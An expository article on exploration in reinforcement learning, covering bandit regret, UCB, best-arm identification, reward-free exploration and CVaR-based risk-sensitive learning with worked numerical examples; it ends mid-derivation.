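# Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Different Definitions of Optimality

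## What exploration is and what "best" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program takes an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. No teacher tells it which action would have been right, so it can find out what an action does only by taking it. Exploration means taking actions whose results are still uncertain in order to learn about them. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. A program that only exploits may settle on a mediocre action and never discover a better one, while a program that only explores collects little reward because it doesn't use what it learns.

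How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how performance is measured. Most of the theory uses expected reward, and its upper and lower bounds on the reward lost to exploration now nearly match for small problems. Other measures are just as easy to state and can rank the same options differently.

### Bandits, regret and optimism

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look identical but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives more everyday examples, such as a news site that chooses which headline to show each visitor and counts the clicks, or a shop that chooses a price for a song and counts the profit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of A options, called arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's payoff distribution. The distributions are fixed but unknown,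 and pulling an arm does not affect the rewards available in later rounds. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked, just as a doctor who prescribes one drug sees how the patient responds to that drug and learns nothing about the others.

Regret is the difference between the mean reward of the best arm and the mean reward of the arm the learner picked, summed over all rounds. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.7 and the learner spends 100 rounds on an arm with a mean reward of 0.5, those rounds add 20 to its regret. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner doesn't know at the start which arm is best, so theważne measure is how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing reward at the same rate forever, whereas slower growth means that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

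The obvious strategy, picking the arm with the best average reward so far, has regret proportional to T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows this with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If the learner starts by trying each arm once, the second arm gives 0 with probability 1/4. Its average then stays at 0, so the learner never picks it again and loses an average of 1/4 per round.

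A crude fix is to pick a random arm in a small fraction of rounds. This works, but the learner keeps testing arms that the evidence has already ruled out. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with √T for better methods. Over a million rounds, that means a regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants and the number of arms.

The better methods use confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range around an arm's observed average that contains the true mean with high probability, and it narrows as pulls accumulate. The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, picks the arm whose interval reaches highest. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the rule in this form: at round t, pick the arm with the largest value of

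average reward so far + √(3 ln t / 2N),

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. Suppose that at round 100 one arm has averaged 0.70 over 90 pulls and another 0.50 over 9 pulls. The first scores 0.70 + 0.28 = 0.98 and the second 0.50 + 0.88 = 1.38, so the learner tries the second, despite its worse record.

This is optimism, which means acting as if each uncertain quantity had the most favourable value the data allow. If an arm is as good as hoped, the learner gets a high reward. If it is worse, trying it lowers its upper bound, which corrects the mistake. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the same logic for whole models of the world, where the learner acts on the highest-reward model it cannot yet exclude. Pessimistic mistakes can persist, because a learner that wrongly dismisses an arm stops collecting the data that would correct its estimate.

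The same argument also bounds the regret. As long as the intervals hold, the best arm's mean is at most its upper bound, which is at most the upper bound of the arm the learner picked. The loss in any round is therefore at most the width of the picked arm's interval. Widths shrink as 1/√N, and adding them up over T pulls spread across A arms gives a total regret of order √(AT), times a logarithmic factor. Foster and Rakhlin also prove that every algorithm suffers regret of order √(AT) on some problem, so UCB's worst-case regret has the best possible order, apart from the logarithmic factor.

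On any one fixed problem, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, much more slowly than √T. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and a worse arm's mean. After about 6 ln T/Δ² pulls, the worse arm's interval is so narrow that UCB picks it again only if some confidence interval has missed its arm's true mean. Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about 6 ln T/Δ in total. This is compatible with the √T rate, which arises in problems whose gaps are so small, around √(A/T), that T rounds are barely enough to detect them.

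### When actions have consequences

In most problems an action also changes what the learner can do next. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models this with a set of S states (such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs), a set of A actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the return is the sum of rewards in one episode. The classical aim, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) states it, is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Regret carries over from bandits, which are MDPs with one state and one step. It is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner played, summed over the K episodes.

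Random exploration is inefficient in bandits, but it can be impractical in problems with many steps. Foster and Rakhlin show this with a "combination lock", a chain of H steps. At each step, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A learner that picks actions at random reaches it with probability 1/2^H, so it needs about a million episodes on average when H is 20 and about a billion when H is 30.

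Optimism works in the lock if the learner plans ahead. UCB-VI estimates the transition probabilities from its counts of past visits, then works backwards from the last step. It scores each action by adding its reward, the estimated value of the states it may lead to, and a bonus that is large when the learner has rarely tried that action in that state. Because the calculation runs backwards, a bonus deep in the chain raises the value of every earlier action that leads towards it. The learner therefore deliberately seeks out unfamiliar states. In the lock, it has to find one right action at each of H positions instead of searching over 2^H action sequences.

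No algorithm can guarantee expected regret below the order of √(H³SAK) across all MDPs of a given size when rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. For years the best algorithms matched this bound only up to factors of log K. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removed those factors for large K. It traced the excess to the bonus, which earlier designs kept large enough to make every estimate optimistic throughout learning. Optimism is a very good guide to exploration, but the new algorithm, which has the best known guarantee, relaxes it slightly by letting the logarithm inside the bonus shrink as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall below the true values, and most of the proof bounds the effect of these underestimates.

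Sample complexity, an alternative to regret, is the number of observations, often counted in episodes, that a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The policy's expected return must be within ε of the best, and the procedure may fail with probability at most δ, where ε and δ are fixed in advance. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rate for MDPs with finitely many states as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.

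All these guarantees apply to problems small enough for the learner to keep a count for every state and action. In larger problems, where neural networks replace tables, Foster and Rakhlin think it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice.

### Three machines and several winners

Expected reward is a natural standard for someone who plays many times and can absorb the losses, but it fits other situations badly. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, mention a driver on the way to an important meeting, who may well prefer a route that takes slightly longer on average but varies little. Formally, this only requires replacing the expected return that the classical problem maximises with another summary of the return's distribution. The replacement can have a large effect on which option is best, as three imaginary slot machines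 show.

- "Steady" always pays 0.5.
- "Gamble" pays 0.8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing.
- "Lottery" pays 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0.3.

| Machine | Mean | Worst outcome | Average of the worst 10% | Expected best of 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lottery | 0.335 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.996 |

Gamble has by far the highest mean, but its worst outcome is the lowest of the three, and steady's is the highest. Steady also has the highest average over the worst 10% of outcomes, an instance of conditional value at risk (CVaR), because gamble's worst 10% are all zeros. Gamble moves ahead again if the average covers more than about the worst 27% of outcomes, because it then includes enough of gamble's good payoffs.

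Lottery looks poor on all these measures, but it is best when only the highest result counts, as it might for someone who can try many designs and keep one. The chance that 100 pulls all miss the jackpot is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the expected best result is 0.994 × 1 + 0.006 × 0.3, or roughly 0.996. Gamble can never exceed 0.8. Gamble has the higher expected maximum with 24 pulls or fewer, and lottery does with 25 or more.

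If we also require that at most 5% of pulls, on average, pay zero, the best rule picks gamble and steady half the time each. It pays zero on exactly 5% of pulls and earns a mean of 0.61. Always picking gamble would break the limit, while steady stays below it but earns a lower mean. A learner that looks for a single best machine will therefore miss the optimum.

The criterion also changes how much regret exploration adds. Over 10,000 pulls judged by the mean, the UCB argument above allows about 1,140 pulls of steady, which lose 0.22 each, and about 370 pulls of lottery, which lose 0.385 each, for a total regret of around 395. Picking at random would give a regret of about 2,000. If the same pulls are judged by the worst outcome, the 1,140 pulls of steady add no regret, while every pull of gamble adds 0.5.

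The evidence a learner needs also depends on what it means by "best". There is a 59% chance that five pulls of gamble all return 0.8, which would make the machine look like a safe improvement on steady to a learner worried about bad outcomes. There is a 36% chance that twenty pulls of lottery all return 0.3, which would hardly matter to a learner seeking a high mean but would badly mislead one seeking the jackpot.

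### What the criterion applies to

"The average of the worst 10%" is an incomplete criterion because it doesn't specify what the 10% is taken from. The difficulty of exploring depends on that choice as well as on the formula.

The risk formula usually applies to the return of one episode, which for the machines means one pull. Steady is then best, as in the table. Longer episodes also allow a choice between applying the formula once, to the rewards of the whole trajectory, and applying it again at every step, to the rewards still to come. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) distinguishes these two approaches.

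One can instead apply the formula to the learner's total reward during learning. Over 100 pulls, gamble yields 72 on average and about 67.6 on average in the worst 10% of runs, while steady yields exactly 50. Gamble is now the better choice under the same formula that ruled it out for a single pull, because good and bad pulls largely cancel over 100 rounds. Exploratory pulls count in full under this interpretation, since their rewards are part of the total.

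Rewards received during exploration do not count if the criterion applies only to the final policy. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) describes a bandit setting in which the learner explores for a fixed number of rounds and regret is measured only on the solution it returns at the end. A run of zero rewards during exploration then gives the learner information without adding to its regret, and exploration uses up only trials.

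A fourth object is the regret itself, which varies from run to run. Much of the literature minimises its expectation, but *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies its whole distribution. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) calls expected regret "only a coarse summary" of how an algorithm behaves. A learner that gets stuck on steady in one run out of twenty, losing 220 over 1,000 pulls, and otherwise loses nothing has an expected regret of 11. A learner that loses 11 in every run has the same expected regret, but in the worst 5% of runs the first loses twenty times as much. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that, even within a single run, total regret cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In drug treatment, for example, these could be rare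 grave complications and frequent mild side effects.

Finally, a criterion can apply to each act. Suppose the 5% limit on zeros holds for every pull rather than on average. Gamble, with its 10% chance of zero, is then forbidden, and the best attainable mean falls from 0.61 to 0.5. The learner also does not know at the start which machine is which, so it may pull gamble by mistake, which breaks the rule even if the machine pays 0.8.

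## When only the final policy counts

When only the learner's final choice counts, exploratory mistakes do not matter, whereas every one matters when a limit applies to each pull. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are ill, so every wrong treatment harms someone who needed a cure. A company testing face cream formulas cares only about the cream it ends up selling, and it loses nothing if the rejected formulas worked badly on its testers.

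When only the final policy counts, low rewards during learning don't count against the learner, though every observation still takes time, money or computing power. The learner therefore doesn't need to balance reward against information, and can choose the observations that most improve its final policy. Researchers call this problem pure exploration.

### Judging the final choice

Simple regret is the gap between the mean of the best arm and the mean of the arm the learner recommends at the end. Cumulative regret, the usual measure, adds up the same gap for the arm pulled in each round. A learner can have a large cumulative regret from testing bad arms and still have zero simple regret if it then recommends the best one.

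In best-arm identification, the learner is judged only on whether it recommends the best arm. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) distinguishes two versions. With a fixed budget, the learner has a set number of pulls and must minimize the probability of error. With fixed confidence, it may err with probability at most δ and must minimize the expected number of pulls. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion also allows an error probability of δ, but any arm whose mean is within ε of the best arm's mean counts as correct.

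A learner can fail by one of these standards and do well by another. Suppose the best arm has mean 0.70 and the learner always recommends an arm with mean 0.69. It fails at best-arm identification every time, but its simple regret is only 0.01, and it satisfies the PAC criterion for any ε of 0.01 or more.

### Why low regret leaves weak evidence

A learner with low cumulative regret can always achieve fairly low simple regret. If it chooses one of its T pulls uniformly at random and recommends the arm pulled then, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by T. For UCB on a fixed problem, this is of order (ln T)/T. But pulling all arms equally often and recommending the one with the highest average reward does far better in the long run, because its simple regret shrinks exponentially in T.

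Bubeck and colleagues proved that some such difference is unavoidable. Suppose a learner keeps its expected cumulative regret within a constant multiple of f(T) on every problem whose rewards are 0 or 1. Take any three or more such arms with different means, all below 1. Then for at least one ordering of these arms, the learner's expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) · e^(−D·f(T)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant that depends on the arms. If f(T) is ln T, as for UCB, this is a power of T, so exponential improvement is impossible. The condition about ordering is there because a learner that always picks the first arm will sometimes be right by luck.

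The proof relies on the fact that a low-regret learner rarely pulls arms that look bad, and so learns little about them. Suppose the best arm has a mean of 0.7 but happens to return only zeros. In some other problem, an arm that returns only zeros is in fact worthless, and low regret there requires pulling it rarely, so the learner must pull it rarely here too. If it pulls the arm ln T times, the chance that all these pulls return zero is 0.3^(ln T), or about 1 in 4,000 when T is 1,000. If it gave the arm a third of the 1,000 pulls, the chance would be about 10^(−174). The proof also supposes that the worst arm returns only zeros. The learner then cannot tell the best arm from the worst, so whatever it recommends is wrong for at least one of the two possible orderings of these arms.

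UCB can still be a good way to find a good arm. In simulations with 20 arms, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB had lower simple regret than equal sampling over moderate numbers of rounds, because it concentrated on the most promising arms. They didn't see equal sampling overtake UCB, since by the time it does, simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent. Both methods also guarantee worst-case simple regret of order √(A/T), up to logarithmic factors. The conflict matters mostly when someone wants near-certainty and can run a long experiment.

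A compromise is to discard the worst arms gradually. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes an algorithm that does this, Successive Rejects, which divides a fixed budget of T pulls into A − 1 phases and drops the arm with the lowest average reward after each phase. Its simple regret is of order exp(−cT/(C ln A)), where c is a numerical constant and C is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior arms.

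Reducing one kind of regret faster can mean reducing the other more slowly, but the same classes of problems are learnable under both. Bubeck and colleagues show that some learner can drive simple regret to zero on every problem in a class if and only if some learner can do the same for cumulative regret per round. They turn a learner of the first kind into one of the second by alternating single exploratory rounds with increasingly long runs of its current recommendation. Neither goal is achievable if there are uncountably many arms with unrelated payoffs.

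### How many observations identify the best arm

Under fixed confidence, Garivier and Kaufmann give a lower bound on the expected number of pulls that holds for every learner with error probability at most δ on every problem with a unique best arm:

expected pulls ≥ T* · kl(δ, 1−δ).

Here kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−y)). It measures the average evidence one observation gives that a 0-or-1 outcome has probability x rather than y. The factor kl(δ, 1−δ) is the total evidence required, and the characteristic time T* is the number of pulls needed per unit of evidence.

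T* depends on the alternative problem that is hardest to rule out, where a different arm is best but the data would look much the same. The learner can choose how to divide its pulls among the arms, and T* is calculated for the division that produces evidence against this alternative fastest.

Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 or 0, with means of 0.7 and 0.5. The alternative hardest to rule out has both means at about 0.60, with the second arm very slightly better. Each pull of either arm yields an average of 0.021 units of evidence against this alternative, so T* is 1/0.021, or about 48. For a 5% error probability, kl(0.05, 0.95) is 2.65, and the learner needs at least 2.65/0.021, or about 126, pulls on average. A 1% error probability raises this to about 214. Halving the gap, with means of 0.6 and 0.5, raises the requirement at 5% to about 524 pulls, roughly four times as many.

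The ideal division is almost even, with 51% of pulls going to the better arm. For the same arms, UCB's regret argument allows only about 2,070 pulls of the worse arm over a million rounds, or 0.2% of the total. With more than two arms, the best arm's ideal share isn't always the largest. For means of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate ideal shares of about 39%, 42% and 19%.

In general the ideal shares depend on the means, which the learner doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm calculates the shares from its current estimates and chooses pulls to match them. It also forces some pulls of every arm, so that a bad early estimate cannot become permanent. It stops when the data sufficiently favour one arm over every alternative. As δ approaches zero, its expected number of pulls matches the lower bound.

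### Exploring before anyone names a reward

If rewards during learning don't count, the learner may not need to see them. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores an MDP and records only states and actions. It is then given a reward function and has to compute a nearly optimal policy for it from the recorded data alone. This suits designers who revise a reward several times before it produces the behaviour they want, because they don't have to collect new data after each revision.

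For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an existing regret-minimising algorithm to learn how to get there. It then collects data by playing a random mixture of the resulting policies. It uses these data to estimate the transition probabilities, from which any standard planning method can compute the final policy. The estimates may be poor for states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, but this does little harm because rewards there barely affect the expected return.

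The same data suffice for every possible reward function. Jin and colleagues prove an upper bound of order S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, and a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε². Later algorithms, listed in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024), reduced the upper bound to S²AH³/ε². *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces part of the improvement to an exploration bonus that falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits.

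The best of these rates is S times the SAH³/ε² episodes needed for one known reward. With a known reward, the learner needs to estimate only the average value of an action's consequences, but without one it needs the probabilities of all S possible next states, since any of them might matter. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning an environment with 1,000 states well enough for any reward takes as many episodes as learning 1,000 separate tasks from scratch. If the designer needs good policies for only N tasks, a method in the same 2024 list needs about SAH⁵ log N/ε² episodes. The extra factor of S is replaced by log N, which is less than 5 for 100 tasks.

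*Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Ni, Liu and Lai, 2024) extends the method to policies judged by the average of their worst fraction τ of returns (CVaR). In each episode, the agent follows the policy with the largest possible estimation error. This choice doesn't depend on the reward or τ, but τ affects when the agent stops, since it continues until its error bound falls below ετ/3. The threshold depends on τ because CVaR divides an average shortfall by τ, which multiplies any error in that shortfall by 1/τ.

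The resulting upper bound is S²AH⁴/(ε²τ²) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bound is S²AH²/(ε²τ). For the worst 5% of returns, τ = 0.05, so the upper bound includes a factor of 1/τ² = 400 and the lower bound a factor of 1/τ = 20. Ni and colleagues call their algorithm near-optimal, but the bounds differ by a factor of H²/τ, which is large when the tail is small and episodes are long.

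### Coverage and information

Another approach, maximum-entropy exploration, directly searches for the policy that spreads its visits most evenly over states or state-action pairs. Entropy measures this evenness as the average of −log d, where d is the share of visits that a state or pair receives. One can treat −log d as a reward. Each visit to a pair that receives half of all visits then gives a reward of 0.69, and each visit to a pair that receives 1% gives 4.6.

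This reward changes whenever the policy does, so many methods repeatedly run a policy, count its visits and recalculate the reward. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) avoid the repeated runs by calculating the visit shares directly from the transition probabilities. Their method performed competitively in small grid worlds with deterministic moves, but they supplied the transition probabilities. In an unknown environment, the agent would have to learn these first, which is much of the purpose of exploration.

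High entropy is also a weak guarantee of complete coverage. Visiting 1,000 states equally often gives an entropy of 6.908, and leaving out one state lowers it only to 6.907. An approximate optimiser could easily miss the difference. In their comparison with an earlier maximum-entropy algorithm, Jin and colleagues show that an optimisation error of order 1/S is small enough to guarantee coverage, but the number of samples needed then grows as S⁵ rather than S².

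Even complete coverage doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies intrinsic rewards, which depend on the agent's own experience rather than on an external task. Under the paper's definition, one policy explores strictly better than another if the first policy's history could be used to simulate what the second would have observed, but not vice versa.

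The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a colourful display, and skipping the inspection to keep the display on. The display follows a known random rule, so the agent can still simulate it after inspecting. If the agent skips the inspection, it cannot work out whether the alarm will ever ring, because the alarm could still ring after any period of silence.

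Several popular rewards nevertheless favour the display. A bonus for rarely seen observations makes every optimal policy skip inspection if the agent plans over at least 64 steps. Rewards for surprising observations and for being able to influence future observations have the same effect. State entropy fails in a separate three-state example, where every optimal policy moves to a random, uninformative state and stays there. The visits look well spread when averaged over many runs, but no run reveals the unknown fact.

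Rewarding information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, works better. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive initial probability, strictly better exploration always yields higher total information gain. Two other measures of belief change give a higher score to learning three facts one at a time than to learning four at once, because the separate changes add up to more. In the alarm example, which has infinitely many possible worlds, information gain favours inspection if later rewards are discounted, but without discounting every policy eventually earns the same total. These constructed examples assume ideal optimisers, so they show that a reward can mislead an agent but not how often this happens in practice.

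### When training has a price

Training always risks some loss. A robot can break while it practises, and people testing a face cream may get a rash. Pure exploration is still a good description if these losses are small compared with the value of a better final choice. The more often people will use that choice, the larger the losses can be.

For the arms with means of 0.7 and 0.5, suppose a learner just meets the lower bound. Reducing its error probability from 5% to 1% takes 88 more pulls, about 43 of them on the worse arm, which lose 8.7 in expected reward. The reduction raises the expected reward of each later use by 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the extra testing makes up for the lost reward only after about 1,100 uses. A web designer might reach that number in minutes, while a doctor treating a rare disease might never reach it. The case for ignoring training losses is strongest in simulation.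 Bubeck and colleagues were originally motivated by computer Go, where a program has limited time to simulate moves before it plays one, and simulating a bad move takes no longer than simulating a good one.

An action taken during training can also make some information permanently unavailable. The reward-free guarantees assume that the agent starts afresh in every episode, so a bad action spoils at most one episode. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with two unknown bits in which the first action reveals one of them and nothing afterwards reveals the other. An agent that gets only one run can't learn both, even though no reward is at stake.

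### Accepting a good enough policy

Much of the effort in best-arm identification goes into distinguishing arms that are nearly equal, where a wrong choice matters least. A satisficing learner, which looks for an option that is good enough, can skip this work. The PAC criterion, for example, accepts any arm within ε of the best. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) shows that finding such an arm is as hard as finding the best arm in a modified, easier problem.

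*Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) calculates that the characteristic time for finding the better of two arms is 8/gap² when their rewards have normally distributed noise of variance 1. A tolerance of ε effectively widens the gap by ε, so the time becomes 8/(gap + ε)².

| Gap between the arms | Characteristic time, best arm | Characteristic time, within 0.1 of the best |
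|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 89 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 556 |
| 0 | infinite | 800 |

For small δ, the number of pulls needed is roughly these figures times ln(1/δ). A tolerance of 0.1 reduces the number of pulls by about half when one arm is clearly better and by 97% when the arms are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, a learner that must identify a single best arm has no correct answer, but a learner with the tolerance can stop and pick either.

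A fixed target can shorten exploration further. Suppose any arm with a mean above 0.5 will do, and the learner starts with one whose mean is 0.7. By the same reasoning as in the Garivier–Kaufmann bound, the learner needs at least about 32 pulls on average to confirm with 95% confidence that this arm meets the target, compared with 126 to show that it beats a rival whose mean is 0.5 but unknown to the learner. The learner also doesn't have to try any other arms. But the saving depends on finding an arm well above the target. Confirming that an arm with mean 0.51 exceeds 0.5 would take more than 13,000 pulls, so a learner with other arms available would usually do better to try one of them.

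## The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) rates an option by its average outcome in the worst fraction τ of cases, whereas simple regret, the PAC criterion and a fixed target all use its overall mean. With τ = 0.05, better results outside the worst 5% of episodes don't raise a policy's score. CVaR equals the ordinary mean when τ = 1.

Regret is now the difference between the best policy's CVaR and that of the learner's policy, summed over episodes. The risk measure is static, so CVaR applies once to each episode's return.

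### A threshold and a shortfall

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define the CVaR of a return X by the formula

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ }.

Here b is a threshold, and the shortfall (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return X falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b increases the first term but also increases the shortfall whenever the return is below b. These effects balance when b is the return that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest.

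The machine called gamble pays 0.8 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. For any b between 0 and 0.8, its expected shortfall is 0.1b, because the return falls short only when the machine pays nothing. With τ = 0.2 the expression becomes b − 0.5b = 0.5b, which is largest at b = 0.8 and gives a CVaR of 0.4. A direct count gives the same value, since half of the worst 20% of outcomes are 0 and the other half are 0.8. With τ = 0.1 the expression is b − b = 0 for every b in this range, so the CVaR is 0 and no single threshold is best, a kind of tie that later complicated the theory.

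For a fixed b, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so a learner can estimate the expected shortfall by averaging and plan to reduce it with standard methods. The learner can then search for the best b.

### Why rare outcomes need more data

A learner needs 29 pulls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if failures occur on 10% of pulls, and 299 if they occur on 1%. Seeing one failure is not enough to estimate how common failures are. Only about τN of N observations fall in the tail, so with τ = 0.05 a thousand episodes provide about 50 observations to average.

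Suppose τ = 0.05 and two arms give rewards of 1 or 0, with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.96. The worst 5% of the first arm's outcomes are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. The second arm gives 0 only 4% of the time, so a fifth of its worst 5% are ones and its CVaR is 0.2. Over 1,000 pulls of each arm, the first gives 50 zeros on average and the second gives 40, but each count typically varies by six or seven by chance. The learner could easily confuse the arms, and pulling the wrong one 1,000 times adds 200 to its regret. If the means were 0.2 apart, at 0.7 and 0.5, the arms would give about 700 and 500 ones, and the difference would be obvious.

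Wang, Kallus and Sun turn this kind of example into a lower bound, using success probabilities of 1 − τ and 1 − τ + ε. The CVaRs are 0 and ε/τ. Each arm's outcomes have a variance of about τ, so the learner needs about τ/ε² pulls to detect the difference of ε in their success rates. If it spreads K episodes over A arms, each arm gets K/A pulls, and differences smaller than about √(τA/K) remain hidden. With ε at this value, the learner loses about ε/τ in a large share of the K episodes, for a total of order

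K × √(τA/K)/τ = √(AK/τ).

The exact theorem covers any τ below 1/2. Once K is large enough, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about √((A − 1)K/τ)/65 on some problem with 0-or-1 rewards.

The corresponding rate for the mean is √(AK). At τ = 0.05, regret over the same number of episodes is therefore about 4.5 times as large as it is for the mean, and the learner needs about 20 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret.

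The argument extends to MDPs through a tree of choices with a coin flip at the end of each branch, which is equivalent to a bandit with many arms. The resulting bound is of order √(SAK/τ). It doesn't contain H because Wang, Kallus and Sun scale each episode's return to lie between 0 and 1 and keep the transition probabilities the same at every step.

These rates are for the worst case, but on a fixed bandit problem regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of episodes, as it can when the objective is the mean. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) gives a lower bound on how often a learner must pull each inferior arm. The bound is large if a payoff distribution with a CVaR as high as the best arm's would produce nearly the same data as the inferior arm. Two algorithms in the paper match this bound in the long run when rewards are bounded.

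### Optimism about a pessimistic criterion

Bernstein-UCB, the bandit algorithm that Wang, Kallus and Sun propose, matches the worst-case lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Before each episode, it calculates the average past shortfall of every arm at each threshold b. It then subtracts a bonus,

√(2τL/N) + L/N,

where N is the number of times it has pulled the arm and L is ln(AK/δ), with δ the probability that the guarantee fails. It puts the reduced shortfall into the CVaR formula, finds the threshold that gives the highest value, and pulls the arm whose value is highest.

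CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes, so the optimistic learner acts as if those outcomes were as mild as the data allow.

The good dependence on τ comes from the factor √τ in the bonus, which follows from Bernstein's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bonus of order √(L/N), using only the range of the rewards. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the shortfall. At the best threshold, the shortfall is positive in at most a fraction τ of cases and never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most τ. Because the formula divides the shortfall by τ, the main part of the bonus raises the estimated CVaR by √(2L/(τN)), compared with about √(L/N)/τ for the simpler bonus. The bonus's smaller term, L/N, keeps the estimate optimistic when rewards take only a few values. An earlier algorithm, Brown-UCB, lacks this term, and its guarantee holds only for continuous rewards.

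The bonus is still large when τ is small. With the three slot machines, 100,000 episodes and τ = δ = 0.05, it adds about 1.10 to an arm's CVaR after 1,000 pulls, more than the whole range of rewards. After 10,000 pulls it adds 0.28. UCB for the mean adds only about 0.13 after 1,000 pulls.

The learner must go through many bad outcomes to find out which policy has few of them. In this example, if the observed frequencies match the true ones, Bernstein-UCB pulls gamble about 2,800 times, and about 280 of those pulls give no reward. Wang, Kallus and Sun's claim that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration" is therefore too strong.

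### Why the policy needs a budget

When episodes have many steps, CVaR is harder to maximise than the mean because the best action can depend on the rewards already collected in the episode. A policy that maximises the mean can ignore those rewards, since they add the same amount to the return whatever action it takes next.

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two steps and τ = 0.25. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

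| Second action | Possible returns | CVaR of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 (50%), 1.5 (50%) | 0.5 |
| Always risky | 0 (12.5%), 1 (12.5%), 1.5 (37.5%), 2.5 (37.5%) | 0.5 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 1 | 0 (12.5%), 1.5 (87.5%) | 0.75 |

After a first reward of 0, the safe action guarantees a total of only 0.5, while the risky action usually raises the total to 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the safe action guarantees 1.5, so there is no reason to take the risky one. No policy that ignores the first reward can score above 0.5, even if it chooses randomly between the two actions.

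In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that the policy needs to remember only one number besides the current state, rather than the whole history. The agent starts the episode with a budget equal to the threshold b and subtracts each reward from it. Any budget left at the end is the shortfall. The agent can then treat the pair (state, remaining budget) as its state and choose actions to minimise the expected shortfall.

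This restores dynamic programming, the method of working backwards from the last step. After the last step, the value of a remaining budget b is b⁺, meaning b if it is positive and zero otherwise. At every earlier step, the value is the smallest expected value that any action can achieve at the next step, after subtracting the reward from the budget. In the example, suppose the starting budget is 1.5:

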